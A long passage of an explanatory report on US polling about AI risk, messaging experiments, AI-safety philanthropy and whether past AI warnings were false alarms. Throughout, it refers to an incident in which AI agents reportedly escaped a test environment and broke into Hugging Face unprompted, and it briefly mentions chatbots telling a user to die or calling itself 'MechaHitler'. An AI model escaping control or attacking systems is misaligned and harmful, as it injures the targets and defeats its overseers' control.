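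In Gallup's polling, by contrast, the share of people saying that AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% by May 2026. The fall is consistent with people relaxing after living with AI for two years without a disaster, though they may also have found chatbots useful. The lack of a disaster doesn't easily explain the later rise, because the quiet period lasted until July 2026, two months after the May poll.

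Growing familiarity with AI doesn't explain the pattern either. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an earlier release with the same title, found that by March 2026 more Americans were using AI but their views of it were getting worse. Seven in ten expected it to reduce the number of jobs.

Nearly all of the rise in concern that Quinnipiac measured between 2025 and September 2026 had happened by its March poll, before the break-in. A pollster who compared only the 2025 and September figures would find a substantial rise and might attribute it to the break-in.

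### Which harms people have in mind

After a summer in which autonomous agents attacked a company without anyone telling them to, Americans still worried more about people using AI to cause harm than about AI acting on its own. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a mid-September poll in which most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but even more worried about people using them to harm others.

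Quinnipiac published no earlier results for this comparison, so the share choosing autonomous agents may have been lower before July. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat all concern about AI as support for Coxon's particular warning. Someone worried about criminals or governments using AI might want its makers to control it more firmly, while Coxon's complaint was that the makers can't be sure of controlling it.

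The public agrees more about what to do than about the harm. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults say the government should give high priority to keeping AI under human control, and as many say the same about protecting workers. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed them down. Only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down instead.

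The support behind such majorities can be weak. The poll questions don't mention drawbacks such as a tax or the loss of a product, and few people will say that human control of AI is unimportant. The polls suggest that a politician who acted on the warnings would meet little opposition from voters, but they don't show whether voters would punish one who did nothing. That depends on how much AI risk matters to voters compared with other issues.

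### Low priority in an election year

Hardly anyone named technology as the country's most important problem in Gallup's July survey. Interviews ended on July 19, the day before OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers, so the answers don't reflect that news. Job fears ranked low, as did the fear of extinction. Only 1% named unemployment or jobs, even though half the country feared that someone in their household would lose a job.

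Prompted questions give much higher figures because they remind people of the issue. In October, AP-NORC asked adults which issues were most important to their vote in the midterm elections and let them choose as many as they liked. AI got 35%, compared with 85% for the economy, 84% for the cost of living, 69% for health care and 64% for the war with Iran, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

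Only the October question mentioned AI, so the difference between under 0.5% in July and 35% in October is not evidence of growth. A fair test of whether the incidents raised salience would need responses to Gallup's open question from September or October. The prompted rankings show only that AI was some way down the list after the incidents.

Economic worries also grew during the same months. In a survey that ended on October 4, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 74% of respondents were very concerned about the price of gasoline and energy, up from 43% in January, before the war. Half were very concerned about the role of AI in the economy. AI therefore had more competition for people's attention in autumn 2026 than a year earlier. If the salience of AI did stay low after the break-in, this competition is a good reason not to attribute the low salience to fatigue with warnings.

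AI matters more to voters where they encounter it locally. In the Quinnipiac poll, 72% opposed an AI data centre in their community. Gallup found that 30% of registered voters considered data-centre construction extremely important to their vote for Congress, about the same share as for climate change in its October survey. A resident can attend a planning meeting about a data centre, read its expected electricity use and vote against the official who approved it, but has no comparable opportunity to act on a fear of extinction.

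### Whether attention lasted into November

Roser published his comparison in mid-November, but the latest of its five surveys ended on October 13. Gallup finished interviewing voters on October 19, about six weeks after Coxon's post. Concern was still high in these October polls. If news about AI fades as quickly as news of a public figure's death, they recorded opinion after the first burst of news had ended.

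Opinion polls don't establish that public attention to AI risk lasted. Concern about climate change stayed high through years of falling coverage, so levels of concern are a poor substitute for counts of news stories or searches. The 2026 US midterm election also kept data centres in campaign news until November 3. Attention might rise after the campaign if other news had been crowding out AI, but it should fall if candidates had been keeping AI in the news. Weekly news and search counts from the month after the vote would distinguish these possibilities much better than another opinion poll.

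### Events that came together

Even a clear rise in concern after July would have been hard to attribute to the break-in. At least four influences overlapped:

- fears about jobs, which were already widespread by June
- the break-in itself and the reports that explained it
- warnings from employees and executives of AI companies
- an election campaign in which data centres were an issue.

Job fears are the oldest of these. In August 2025, 71% of Americans were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, and 67% expected consequences that people could not control, according to Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025). By June 2026, 53% feared that AI could cost them or someone in their household a job, according to Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026). That poll followed a wave of job cuts that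 companies had linked to AI. Young adults in particular are growing more concerned about AI and more afraid that it will take jobs, according to McClain and Park's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

These fears can affect answers to questions about other risks. CBS News found that people who expect AI to take jobs are also more pessimistic about it in other respects. A worker who has just lost his job may tell a pollster that AI threatens humanity because he is angry at AI, and the break-in may have nothing to do with his answer.

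The incidents helped cause the warnings, so the two are nearly impossible to separate. The July letter came after the escape from the test environment, and politicians and journalists covering Coxon could use the break-in as evidence. The appeals by executives were also unusual. When the head of a company says that his own industry should slow down, listeners may reasonably conclude that he knows something they don't, or they may suspect that he wants rules that would hold back competitors. Three-quarters of Americans told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

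The flat results could also be confounded. The break-in could have raised concern while something else, such as party politics, lowered it by a similar amount. President Trump opposed slowing AI development, which may have made Republicans who trust him less worried and Democrats more worried. In June, before the break-in, Pew found a modest gap between the parties, with 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans more concerned than excited. In the September AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. The two polls asked different questions, so they can't show that the gap grew, but in surveys on climate change, the national average held steady while the two parties moved apart in a similar way.

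A survey of the same people in June and September could largely settle this. Researchers could compare those who had heard of the break-in with those who had not, and check whether Republicans' and Democrats' views moved in opposite directions. Comparisons with countries that had no election would also help, since the news from Hugging Face and Anthropic reached them at the same time.

### Extinction or present harms: the experiments

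Campaigners disagree about whether to warn people of extinction or of nearer harms such as lost jobs. Some object that extinction warnings distract people from damage AI is already doing. In a 2025 article, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this objection in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They showed participants news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits, then asked how concerned they were about various risks.

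The headlines about catastrophe raised concern about catastrophic risks and did not reduce concern about immediate harms. Whichever headlines they had read, participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophic risks. This agrees with what researchers found when COVID-19 arrived, that worry about one danger need not reduce worry about another. But the experiments measured readers' concern shortly after they saw a few headlines, not competition for news space. An editor who runs a story on extinction may still have to drop one on biased hiring software.

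Trippenbach and colleagues oppose extinction messages for a different reason, arguing that they fail to get people to act. They say people avoid reminders of death, misjudge how fast exponential growth is, and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They think campaigners should talk about jobs and children to build support for regulating AI, which would reduce the severe risks as well.

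To test this, they asked 1,063 Americans in October 2025 which messages would make them most likely to take action, such as signing a petition. The survey used 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, extinction, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each participant answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time, so each message appeared about 3,500 times. A message scores zero if participants chose it as most and least compelling equally often, and below zero if they chose it as least compelling more often.

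Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children. Messages about extinction came last overall and last or second to last in most groups, though they ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24. This is good evidence that more Americans find a single line of text compelling when it is about jobs or children than when it is about extinction.

The method can't show that extinction messages don't work, because it measures only preference among the 18 messages. Some would get negative scores even if all of them persuaded everybody. Participants did not sign anything, and the study did not compare them with people who had read no message. With only three messages per theme, one poorly worded message can lower the average, as happened with mental health, where a single message about an AI therapist accounted for the theme's negative score.

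The proposed psychological explanation fits the results only partly. If reminders of death put people off, messages about weapons of mass destruction should have done as badly as those about extinction, but they did better. Stories of teenagers who had killed themselves are also reminders of death, yet they drove much of the interest in children's safety. The paper acknowledges a similar difficulty with *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that strongly affected its audience. It responds that people had seen photographs of Hiroshima, and that many had lived through the bombing of cities.

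That reply makes the argument about the lack of a precedent rather than about death. The nuclear freeze movement brought up to a million people to a rally against a danger that could kill them all, so fear of death can't be an absolute barrier. If the lack of a precedent was the barrier, it should have weakened in July 2026, when newspapers could describe something AI agents had actually done. The message test took place nine months earlier, so it may be out of date on this point. Coxon's post, which was explicitly about the danger to everyone's lives, suggests it may be, although nobody knows how many of the people who saw the post then took any action.

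Jobs have their own weakness as a campaign theme. In focus groups, people cared deeply about losing their work but rarely connected it with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. By then, many people had worried about jobs for years without forming a mass movement, and Trippenbach and colleagues make the same complaint about extinction. They all work for campaign and policy groups and want stricter rules on AI, so they had a professional interest in finding a theme that works, but no obvious reason to prefer one theme over another.

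A long, detailed argument may have effects that a single line does not. In March 2026 Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He then talked for about 35 minutes with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised objections, and audience questions followed. Kestin and Soares asked people before and after how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly severe if companies continued largely unimpeded. Of about 180 people present, 89 answered both times, and their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

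The rise depended on how much they had already heard about the subject:

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Average change in estimate, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | −4 |

This is consistent with habituation, since the people who had heard the argument most often responded least. The simplest alternative, that they were already persuaded and had less room to move, is less likely because familiar and unfamiliar people gave similar estimates beforehand. The better-informed may also have already heard the objections and settled on an opinion, so one more evening gave them little reason to change it. That would be a sensible response and wouldn't mean they had stopped listening.

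The audience was far from typical. People who attend an evening talk on the risk of AI killing everyone are probably already interested in the subject, and their average estimate was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. The study had no comparison group, one of its two investigators gave the talk, and participants may have felt some pressure to say that it had affected them. They also answered the second survey immediately after the talk, so the effect could have faded within days.

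Trippenbach and colleagues expect public pressure over everyday harms to lead to rules that also reduce catastrophic risks. This is the most important assumption behind the advice on concrete messages, and the experiments do not test it. Someone who joins a campaign because she fears losing her job may support retraining grants, a tax on automation or a ban on replacing certain workers, none of which would stop an AI system from escaping its makers' control. To test the assumption, researchers would have to follow people who had heard different messages and later ask which laws they supported, including some that do not protect jobs, such as mandatory safety tests.

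## Who pays for work on AI risk and what changes their giving

Most of the money for research and campaigns on AI risk comes from a handful of very rich people, so changes in public opinion have little direct effect on it. They gave tens of millions of dollars a year before 2022 and are expected to give more than $1 billion in 2026. The steepest rise began before the break-in at Hugging Face. The largest funder attributes this rise to faster progress in AI and the prospect of new donors, and doesn't mention public attention.

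Foundation staff have read arguments about AI risk for a decade, and the largest foundations have increased their giving. This counts against the idea that repeated warnings wear out the people who hear them most often. The sample is biased, though, because donors who lost interest years ago would have dropped out of the figures.

### What the totals include

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, mainly distributes the fortune of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that the couple gave $1 million to the Future of Life Institute around 2015 and $30 million to OpenAI's non-profit in 2017. The Centre for Effective Altruism estimated that all spending on AI safety in 2017 was about $9 million, which can't include the whole OpenAI grant. For 2019, the careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated that effective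 altruists spent about $40 million.

The second long-standing funder is the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which mostly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Long-Term Future Fund makes smaller grants from pooled donations. Longview, which helped replace MacArthur's nuclear money, also directs grants for AI safety. Macroscopic Ventures is a Swiss non-profit that also invests for profit. The FTX Future Fund relied on the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and lasted nine months.

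In the table, the 2022 and 2023 figures for AI and the lower 2024 figure for Coefficient come from *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*. Coefficient's other figures come from Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. The SFF column totals the grant rounds in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* and *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. Most of the rest comes from *AI safety funder bulletin*, a summer 2026 digest that describes many of its numbers as best guesses.

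| Year | Coefficient Giving, AI only | SFF, all causes | Other funders, AI only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | | $2.0M (one round) | |
| 2020 | | $5.4M | |
| 2021 | | $19.4M | |
| 2022 | | $18.1M | FTX Future Fund, about $32M by August |
| 2023 | $46M | $42.3M | Long-Term Future Fund, about $4.3M |
| 2024 | $63.6M or $168M | $24.0M | Long-Term Future Fund, about $4M |
| 2025 | $351M | $34.3M | Longview, over $60M; Macroscopic, about $30M |
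| 2026 | Over $1 billion expected | $20–40M planned | Longview, about $350M, and OpenAI Foundation, about $250M (rough forecasts) |

Coefficient has two figures for 2024 because people define AI safety differently. The lower one covers research on severe risks from advanced AI, while Coefficient's own figure covers technical safety, security and "fieldbuilding" (training and recruiting people). Comparing the $46 million for 2023 with the $351 million for 2025 would therefore exaggerate the growth. Coefficient's own series is safer for measuring growth, and it doubled in 2025 and roughly tripled in 2026.

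The SFF column includes some work on other dangers. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, AI received 86% of SFF's 2025 money. $9.7 million of that year's total depends on grantees finding other donors to match it.

Commitments also differ from annual spending, because grantees will spend much of the money Coefficient committed in 2026 in later years. Those commitments include $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory.

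Adding every programme's total together would count some dollars twice. The Long-Term Future Fund got about 40% of its 2022 money from Open Philanthropy. SFF's total for 2023 includes $9.62 million in grants that a separate programme, Lightspeed Grants, organised with Tallinn's money. Tallinn also contributed to the AI Safety Fund, which has over $10 million from AI companies and philanthropists, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

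### The collapse of FTX

The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 and gave AI safety about $32 million by August, more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave to all causes that year. FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, the Future Fund closed, and recipients had to return many of the gifts it had made since August.

The loss of a donor's wealth is enough to explain the closure. Sam Bankman-Fried, who had run FTX, was later sentenced to 25 years for fraud. ChatGPT appeared nineteen days after the bankruptcy, so the money disappeared just before public interest in AI grew rapidly. As with MacArthur's exit from nuclear work, grantees would have been wrong to read the closure as a judgement on their warnings.

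### Grants after ChatGPT

Public interest surged in 2023, but grants from the largest funder, Open Philanthropy, stayed near their usual level. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* puts Open Philanthropy's AI grants since 2017 at about $336 million. That implies an average of $38 million to $48 million a year from 2017 to 2022, depending on whether the total includes 2024. Open Philanthropy gave $46 million in 2023, the year of the two open letters, and 38% more in 2024 by the same count.

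Tallinn's giving changed faster. SFF's total rose from $18.1 million in 2022 to $42.3 million in 2023, or $32.7 million excluding Lightspeed. In the first half of 2023, it distributed $21 million after estimating that it would distribute $10 million. The announcements don't explain why. Public attention might have influenced Tallinn, but he may also have changed his own view of the danger, or received better proposals from groups that had lost FTX money. His giving then fell by 43% in 2024, although Americans were still much more concerned about AI than they had been in 2022.

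Companies and smaller funders added money too. OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for safety research in December 2023, two months after the AI Safety Fund began. Unlike private donors, the companies were facing calls for regulation, which gave them a reason to respond to public attention. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* lists four new funders, including Lightspeed, that together planned to give $8.5 million to $9.7 million in a year. It was unclear how much of this money was additional.

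*It looks like there are some good funding opportunities* argued that by late 2024 there were still more good projects than money to fund them. The post correctly predicted that more donors would arrive as AI safety became mainstream. It also predicted that they would fill the most pressing gaps within a couple of years.

### The increase of 2025 and 2026

In August 2026 Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to its AI portfolio, slightly more than in all of 2025. Much of the increase was planned before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. In a job notice with a May 17 deadline, Coefficient said it was allocating around $1 billion in 2026 to AI safety and catastrophic biological risks together. It later forecast over $1 billion for AI alone, so it did raise its plans after the spring, but by much less than the August figure suggests.

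Longview's giving had also risen sharply before July. According to *AI safety funder bulletin*, the total on Longview's website rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June. That six-month increase is nearly three times what Longview directed in all of 2025. The bulletin forecasts the full year by simply doubling the increase.

The head of Coefficient's work on AI and biosecurity gives two main reasons for the urgency. The first is that AI capable of transforming society may arrive within a few years, a belief based on the progress of AI systems, their use in programming and the revenue of AI companies. The second is that many new donors are expected. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so money now could help them use larger sums well later.

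Only the belief about timing is specific to AI. Coefficient was also expanding its work on global health and farm animals. *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) gives the fullest explanation of this wider growth, which it attributes mainly to Tuna and Moskovitz's wish to give faster. For 2026, they first allocated $175 million to the recommendations of GiveWell, which looks for highly effective health charities, and then raised the amount to $1 billion.

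Alarm about AI doesn't obviously make malaria nets more urgent, so giving to health charities is a useful comparison for giving to AI safety. If both grew equally steeply, shorter AI timelines can't explain the whole increase in AI grants. Donors' wealth and their wish to spend sooner probably explain a good part of it. The effects of wealth and shorter timelines are hard to separate fully, because the new money Coefficient expects comes largely from the growth of AI companies.

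The supply of projects also mattered, and Coefficient has been trying to increase it. It encouraged grantees to propose larger budgets and gave $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. It says staff time, rather than money, is now the main limit on its work.

Public attention may still have influenced these decisions, even though the stated reasons don't mention it. Coefficient's description of Redwood's grant mentions that Redwood's chief scientist helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, but the reasons Coefficient gives concern what AI can do rather than harm it has done. A conditional warning becomes more urgent as its condition gets closer, so a donor who follows AI research can grow more alarmed during years when the public sees nothing happen.

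Tuna also has a reason to fund work on AI risk before any disaster happens. She told Forbes India that early accidents led the United States to regulate nuclear power almost out of existence, and that earlier, more thoughtful rules could have prevented them.

### Money from AI companies and their staff

The expected wave of donations comes mostly from people who own shares in AI companies. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at that price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimates that the same promise was worth about $37.8 billion in February, when investors valued the company at $380 billion. The promise nearly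 tripled in value because the company's valuation rose, not because the founders became more generous or more worried about AI.

Anthropic employees may add a great deal. UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* reports TechCrunch's estimate that staff have pledged about $23 billion in shares and that the company could add about $53 billion in matching donations. About half of the employees take part in the matching programme, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). The public benefit fund accounts for the remaining $80 billion of TechCrunch's $156 billion total. Its first announced commitment is $200 million to study AI's effects on workers, so it may do little for research on severe risks.

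A pledge can also take years to become a grant, and the record of OpenAI's non-profit is a reason for caution. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reports that the non-profit's expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, after OpenAI set up its for-profit business. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that it disbursed about $7.6 million in 2024, including $1 million for the AI Safety Fund. In October 2025 it committed $25 billion to health and AI resilience without setting a time frame.

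The foundation has since promised at least $1 billion for 2026 across all its causes. Its "AI resilience" work includes preparing for natural epidemics and protecting young users, as well as making models safer. The $250 million in the table is a guess at how much is for AI safety.

*AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026), a report on an interview with Coefficient's chief executive Alexander Berger, gives a projection of roughly $40 billion a year in extra American giving if both Anthropic and OpenAI go public. That figure covers all charitable causes, and nobody knows how much would go to AI risk.

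### Small donors

Small donors contribute very little to these totals. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* bases its estimate of their giving on Giving What We Can, whose members promise at least 10% of their lifetime income to charity. Members gave $22.7 million in 2021, about a tenth of it to charities concerned with the long-term future. The post's rough guess is that they give about $1 million a year to AI safety, a thousandth of what Coefficient expected to commit in 2026. Even if their giving had risen tenfold after the break-in, the totals would hardly have changed.

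This estimate is based on giving from before the 2023 letters, and the large funders' figures don't separate out small gifts. Neither can show whether small donations rose after the letters or after the incidents of 2026, or whether any rise lasted.

The Long-Term Future Fund's payouts weakly suggest that the letters did not bring a large and lasting increase in small gifts. About half of the fund's 2022 money came from direct donations, so such an increase would probably have helped sustain its payouts. The fund granted $6.67 million in 2023 and $5.4 million in 2024, although it had planned to grant $8.4 million. The bulletin's latest estimate is about $3 million a year. But the fund was also becoming more independent of Open Philanthropy and later reorganised, so its payouts may have fallen for other reasons.

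A charity that takes small gifts could answer the question by publishing how many people gave for the first time in each month since 2022, and what share of them gave again a year later. Counting donors would work better than adding up their gifts, because one engineer with Anthropic shares can give more than thousands of ordinary supporters combined.

There are reasons to expect a smaller response than after a natural disaster. Tsunami donors could pay for food and shelter, but the break-in left no survivors in need. A new donor would have to work out which research group or campaign to fund, and she might also think that billionaires already give enough.

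The prospect of large donations could also affect when small donors give. Transformer reports that Jeff Kaufman, of the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, argued that a donor's dollar does more good now if a charity will receive a great deal of money next year. On that reasoning, small donors should give early and look for neglected causes once the large gifts arrive. A later fall in small donations to AI safety could then be a sensible response to those gifts rather than a sign of fatigue.

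### Governments

Governments have a more direct reason to respond to public attention. In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared and a month after the letter asking for a pause, the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI models. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* counts roughly the same amount, $111 million, for AI safety in 2024, although the government's money may have covered several years.

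The taskforce became what is now the UK AI Security Institute, which was still funding work three years later. Its Alignment Project, which supports outside researchers, has more than £27 million, including $7.5 million from OpenAI, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*.

In the United States, the National Science Foundation planned to spend $20 million on AI safety research in 2023 and 2024, but a quarter of that came from Open Philanthropy. Public programmes can thus depend partly on the same private donors, which would make them a poor substitute if several of those donors withdrew at once.

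### If the largest funder left

*AI safety funder bulletin* lists about $554 million in grants for AI safety in 2025. Coefficient gave $400 million of this, or 72%, by the bulletin's count.

| Year | Total counted | Coefficient's part | Share | Left without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, narrower count | $111M | $64M | 57% | $48M |
| 2025 | $554M | $400M | 72% | $154M |
| 2026, forecast | About $1.8 billion | $1 billion | 56% | About $0.8 billion |

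Coefficient's share for 2025 changes little if one uses its own figure of $351 million, which would make the share 70%. Its 2024 share changes more, rising from 57% with the narrow figure to 78% with Coefficient's figure of $168 million.

Coefficient's departure would therefore remove a larger share of its field's money than MacArthur's did, since MacArthur supplied between a third and almost half of nuclear funding. Some other funders would lose money too, because Moskovitz is among the initial backers of Lightcone Commons, a new grant programme, and Coefficient has donated to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes grants.

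The $154 million left over in 2025 would still have exceeded the total counted for 2024, even allowing for some difference in scope. The field would shrink drastically but not disappear. Some grantees would lose far more than others, depending on who funds them, and multi-year grants would delay the losses.

Coefficient's forecast share for 2026 is lower mainly because of Longview and the OpenAI Foundation, whose figures are the least certain. If neither gave anything, Coefficient's share would be about 85%.

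### For and against relying on one funder

A dominant funder with a large staff can act quickly. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient approved $10 million for him to set up an institute. Small donors would struggle to raise $160 million for an organisation with no track record. A committed donor can also keep giving for years while public attention is low, as Tuna and Moskovitz did before ChatGPT.

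The same arrangement means that if Coefficient's staff misjudge which research matters, their mistake affects most of the field's money. A typical Coefficient grant now needs the approval of only one person besides its main investigator. Grantees may also hesitate to criticise the organisation that funds them, and this problem extends to journalism. Transformer's article on Anthropic's wealth discloses that Coefficient is the publication's primary funder.

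SFF has tried to reduce these risks. Twelve evaluators took part in its 2025 round, so the decisions did not rest on Tallinn's judgement alone. He still supplied the money and could adjust the final amounts. SFF's matching pledges are meant to bring in other donors and make grantees more independent. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for example, could receive $1.6 million, but nearly $1.4 million of that required matching donations.

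Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs an animal welfare charity, told the Associated Press that effective altruists learned from Bankman-Fried's downfall not to rely too heavily on any one funder. In the same article, carried by KSL, Berger said he does not expect Coefficient to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role" as new donors arrive.

New donors make the field less vulnerable to one person changing their mind. They do less to protect it from a fall in share prices if most of them got rich from the same few companies. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on the market value of the companies being scrutinized. Redwood, which helped investigate OpenAI's agents, relies on a funder that is planning for a large influx of AI money.

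Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021. In early 2025 he and his wife moved the stake into a non-profit vehicle, partly to dispel any appearance of a conflict of interest, so they can no longer profit from it personally. But if the vehicle still holds the shares, a higher share price means more money for grants, including grants to people who want AI development to slow down.

Floods and tsunamis generally bring in donations when public attention is highest. A serious AI accident could instead reduce funding for safety work just as the public began to demand it, if investors sold AI shares and the donors who hold them had less to give. Donors can protect their giving by selling shares early and holding other investments, but many Anthropic employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

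## Have warnings about AI been false alarms?

By late 2026, people had been warning about AI for more than a decade, and no catastrophe had followed. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, said at a conference in late 2024 that AI safety advocates had "a crying wolf problem" because "systems keep being released and keep not ending the world".

Spelled out, the accusation has three premises:

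1. Advocates predicted that particular AI systems would do serious harm, or that serious harm would come by a particular date.
2. The harm did not come.
3. People whose predictions fail deserve less belief the next time.

If all three premises are true, later warnings about AI deserve less belief. Most of the dispute is about the first premise, because a prediction can't have failed if nobody made it. Anyone can check that premise, because the best-known warnings are still online.

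### What four well-known warnings predicted

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote passable paragraphs of text, and declined to release the full version. The announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), lists the misuses that worried the company: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts on social media, and spam and phishing. It gives no date by which any of these would happen. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. The announcement does not mention extinction or use the phrase "too dangerous", although critics often recall that OpenAI considered GPT-2 too dangerous to release.

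OpenAI then released the model in steps. The first public version was 8% the size of the full one, according to MIT Technology Review. In August OpenAI wrote that it planned to release the full model within a few months unless partners' findings or misuse of the half-size version changed its mind. Neither did, and in November OpenAI released the full model and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI had not found anyone doing so.

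OpenAI's caution about GPT-2 looks excessive in hindsight. Readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 they gave the half-size version's. But OpenAI had warned about misuse of such models, which it expected to become more likely as the models' writing improved. Nine months without visible harm from GPT-2 are therefore weak evidence about the risks of its successors.

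The Future of Life Institute's March 2023 letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, phrases its gravest fears as questions, such as "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" The signatories wanted a pause of at least six months, but they did not expect a disaster when the six months ran out. They made one flat prediction, that AI "will cause" dramatic economic and political disruptions, especially to democracy, but gave no date. By late 2026, companies had linked some job cuts to AI, which is well short of dramatic disruption.

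Critics have a better case against the letter's threshold. The signatories wanted companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and companies went on to train many of them without a catastrophe. Readers who took the letter to mean that the next model might be fatal have some reason to feel misled. But the signatories wrote that developers should build powerful systems only once they are confident that the risks are manageable. A run of harmless models doesn't refute that demand for proof of safety.

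The one-sentence statement of May 2023 calls for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) explains that the risk comes from "advanced, future AI systems". The statement gives no date, system or probability, so it made no prediction that could have failed by 2026. A reader could still reject it if she found the arguments for it poor.

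Only the fourth warning has dates. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how AI might progress to superintelligence. In the scenario, AI matches the best human programmers at AI research in March 2027, while working faster and more cheaply. By December it far exceeds the best humans at every mental task. Neither date had arrived by late 2026.

Even these dates are less firm than they look. In November 2025 the team added a note that 2027 had been its most likely single year at publication, and that its median forecasts were somewhat later. A forecaster's most likely year and median can differ a lot. Someone who gives 2027 a 15% chance and every other year less has 2027 as her most likely year, but sees an 85% chance that the event will come in another year or never. Eli Lifland said in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP,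 that the team had accepted a trade-off, because a detailed story is less likely to come true than a vague one.

Several newspapers mistakenly compared the old most likely year with the team's new medians and reported that the forecasters had put off the destruction of humanity. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, objected in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Its forecasts had moved later during 2025, but by less than this comparison implies. Coverage like this can easily lead the public to believe that a prediction has failed before its date arrives.

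AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that, on things the group could count, progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the speed the AI 2027 scenario predicted. For example, the scenario had AI solving 85% of the problems in a standard programming test by mid-2025, and the best real score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue, however, grew slightly faster than predicted. Later in 2026 the group raised its estimate of overall progress to between 70% and 90% of the predicted speed. The forecasters graded their own predictions, but they had published them beforehand, so a sceptic can check the grades.

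They may also have been too reassuring at least once. In their scenario, incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when one chatbot told a user to die, have stopped by late 2025. But in July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began calling itself "MechaHitler". The group was unsure whether to count this against its forecast, because users had partly provoked the behavior.

| Claim | Type | Outcome by late 2026 |
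|---|---|---|
| People could use GPT-2 for spam, fakes and abuse (2019) | Conditional on release | OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse by November 2019 |
| AI will cause dramatic economic and political disruption (pause letter, 2023) | Open-ended | Some job losses, nothing on the scale described |
| AI could cause human extinction (statement, 2023) | Conditional on future systems, with no date | Untested |
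| How fast AI would progress in 2025 (*AI 2027*) | Dated | Slower than predicted, mostly in the right direction |
| Superintelligence by December 2027 (*AI 2027*) | Dated, as the most likely year | Not yet due, and its forecasters expect it later |

None of the four fits the first premise well. The only claims with a date attached that have failed are about the speed of progress in 2025, and they were wrong by a moderate amount.

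### Looking for a failed prediction elsewhere

Four famous documents are a small sample, and someone less careful may have made the kind of prediction that Roose had in mind. The writer Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse found that people who accused AI safety advocates of crying wolf did not cite a specific failed prediction, so she asked her Twitter followers for examples. Nobody sent her a prediction of catastrophe whose date had passed. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and many of them probably agreed with her already, so this is only modest evidence that no such prediction exists.

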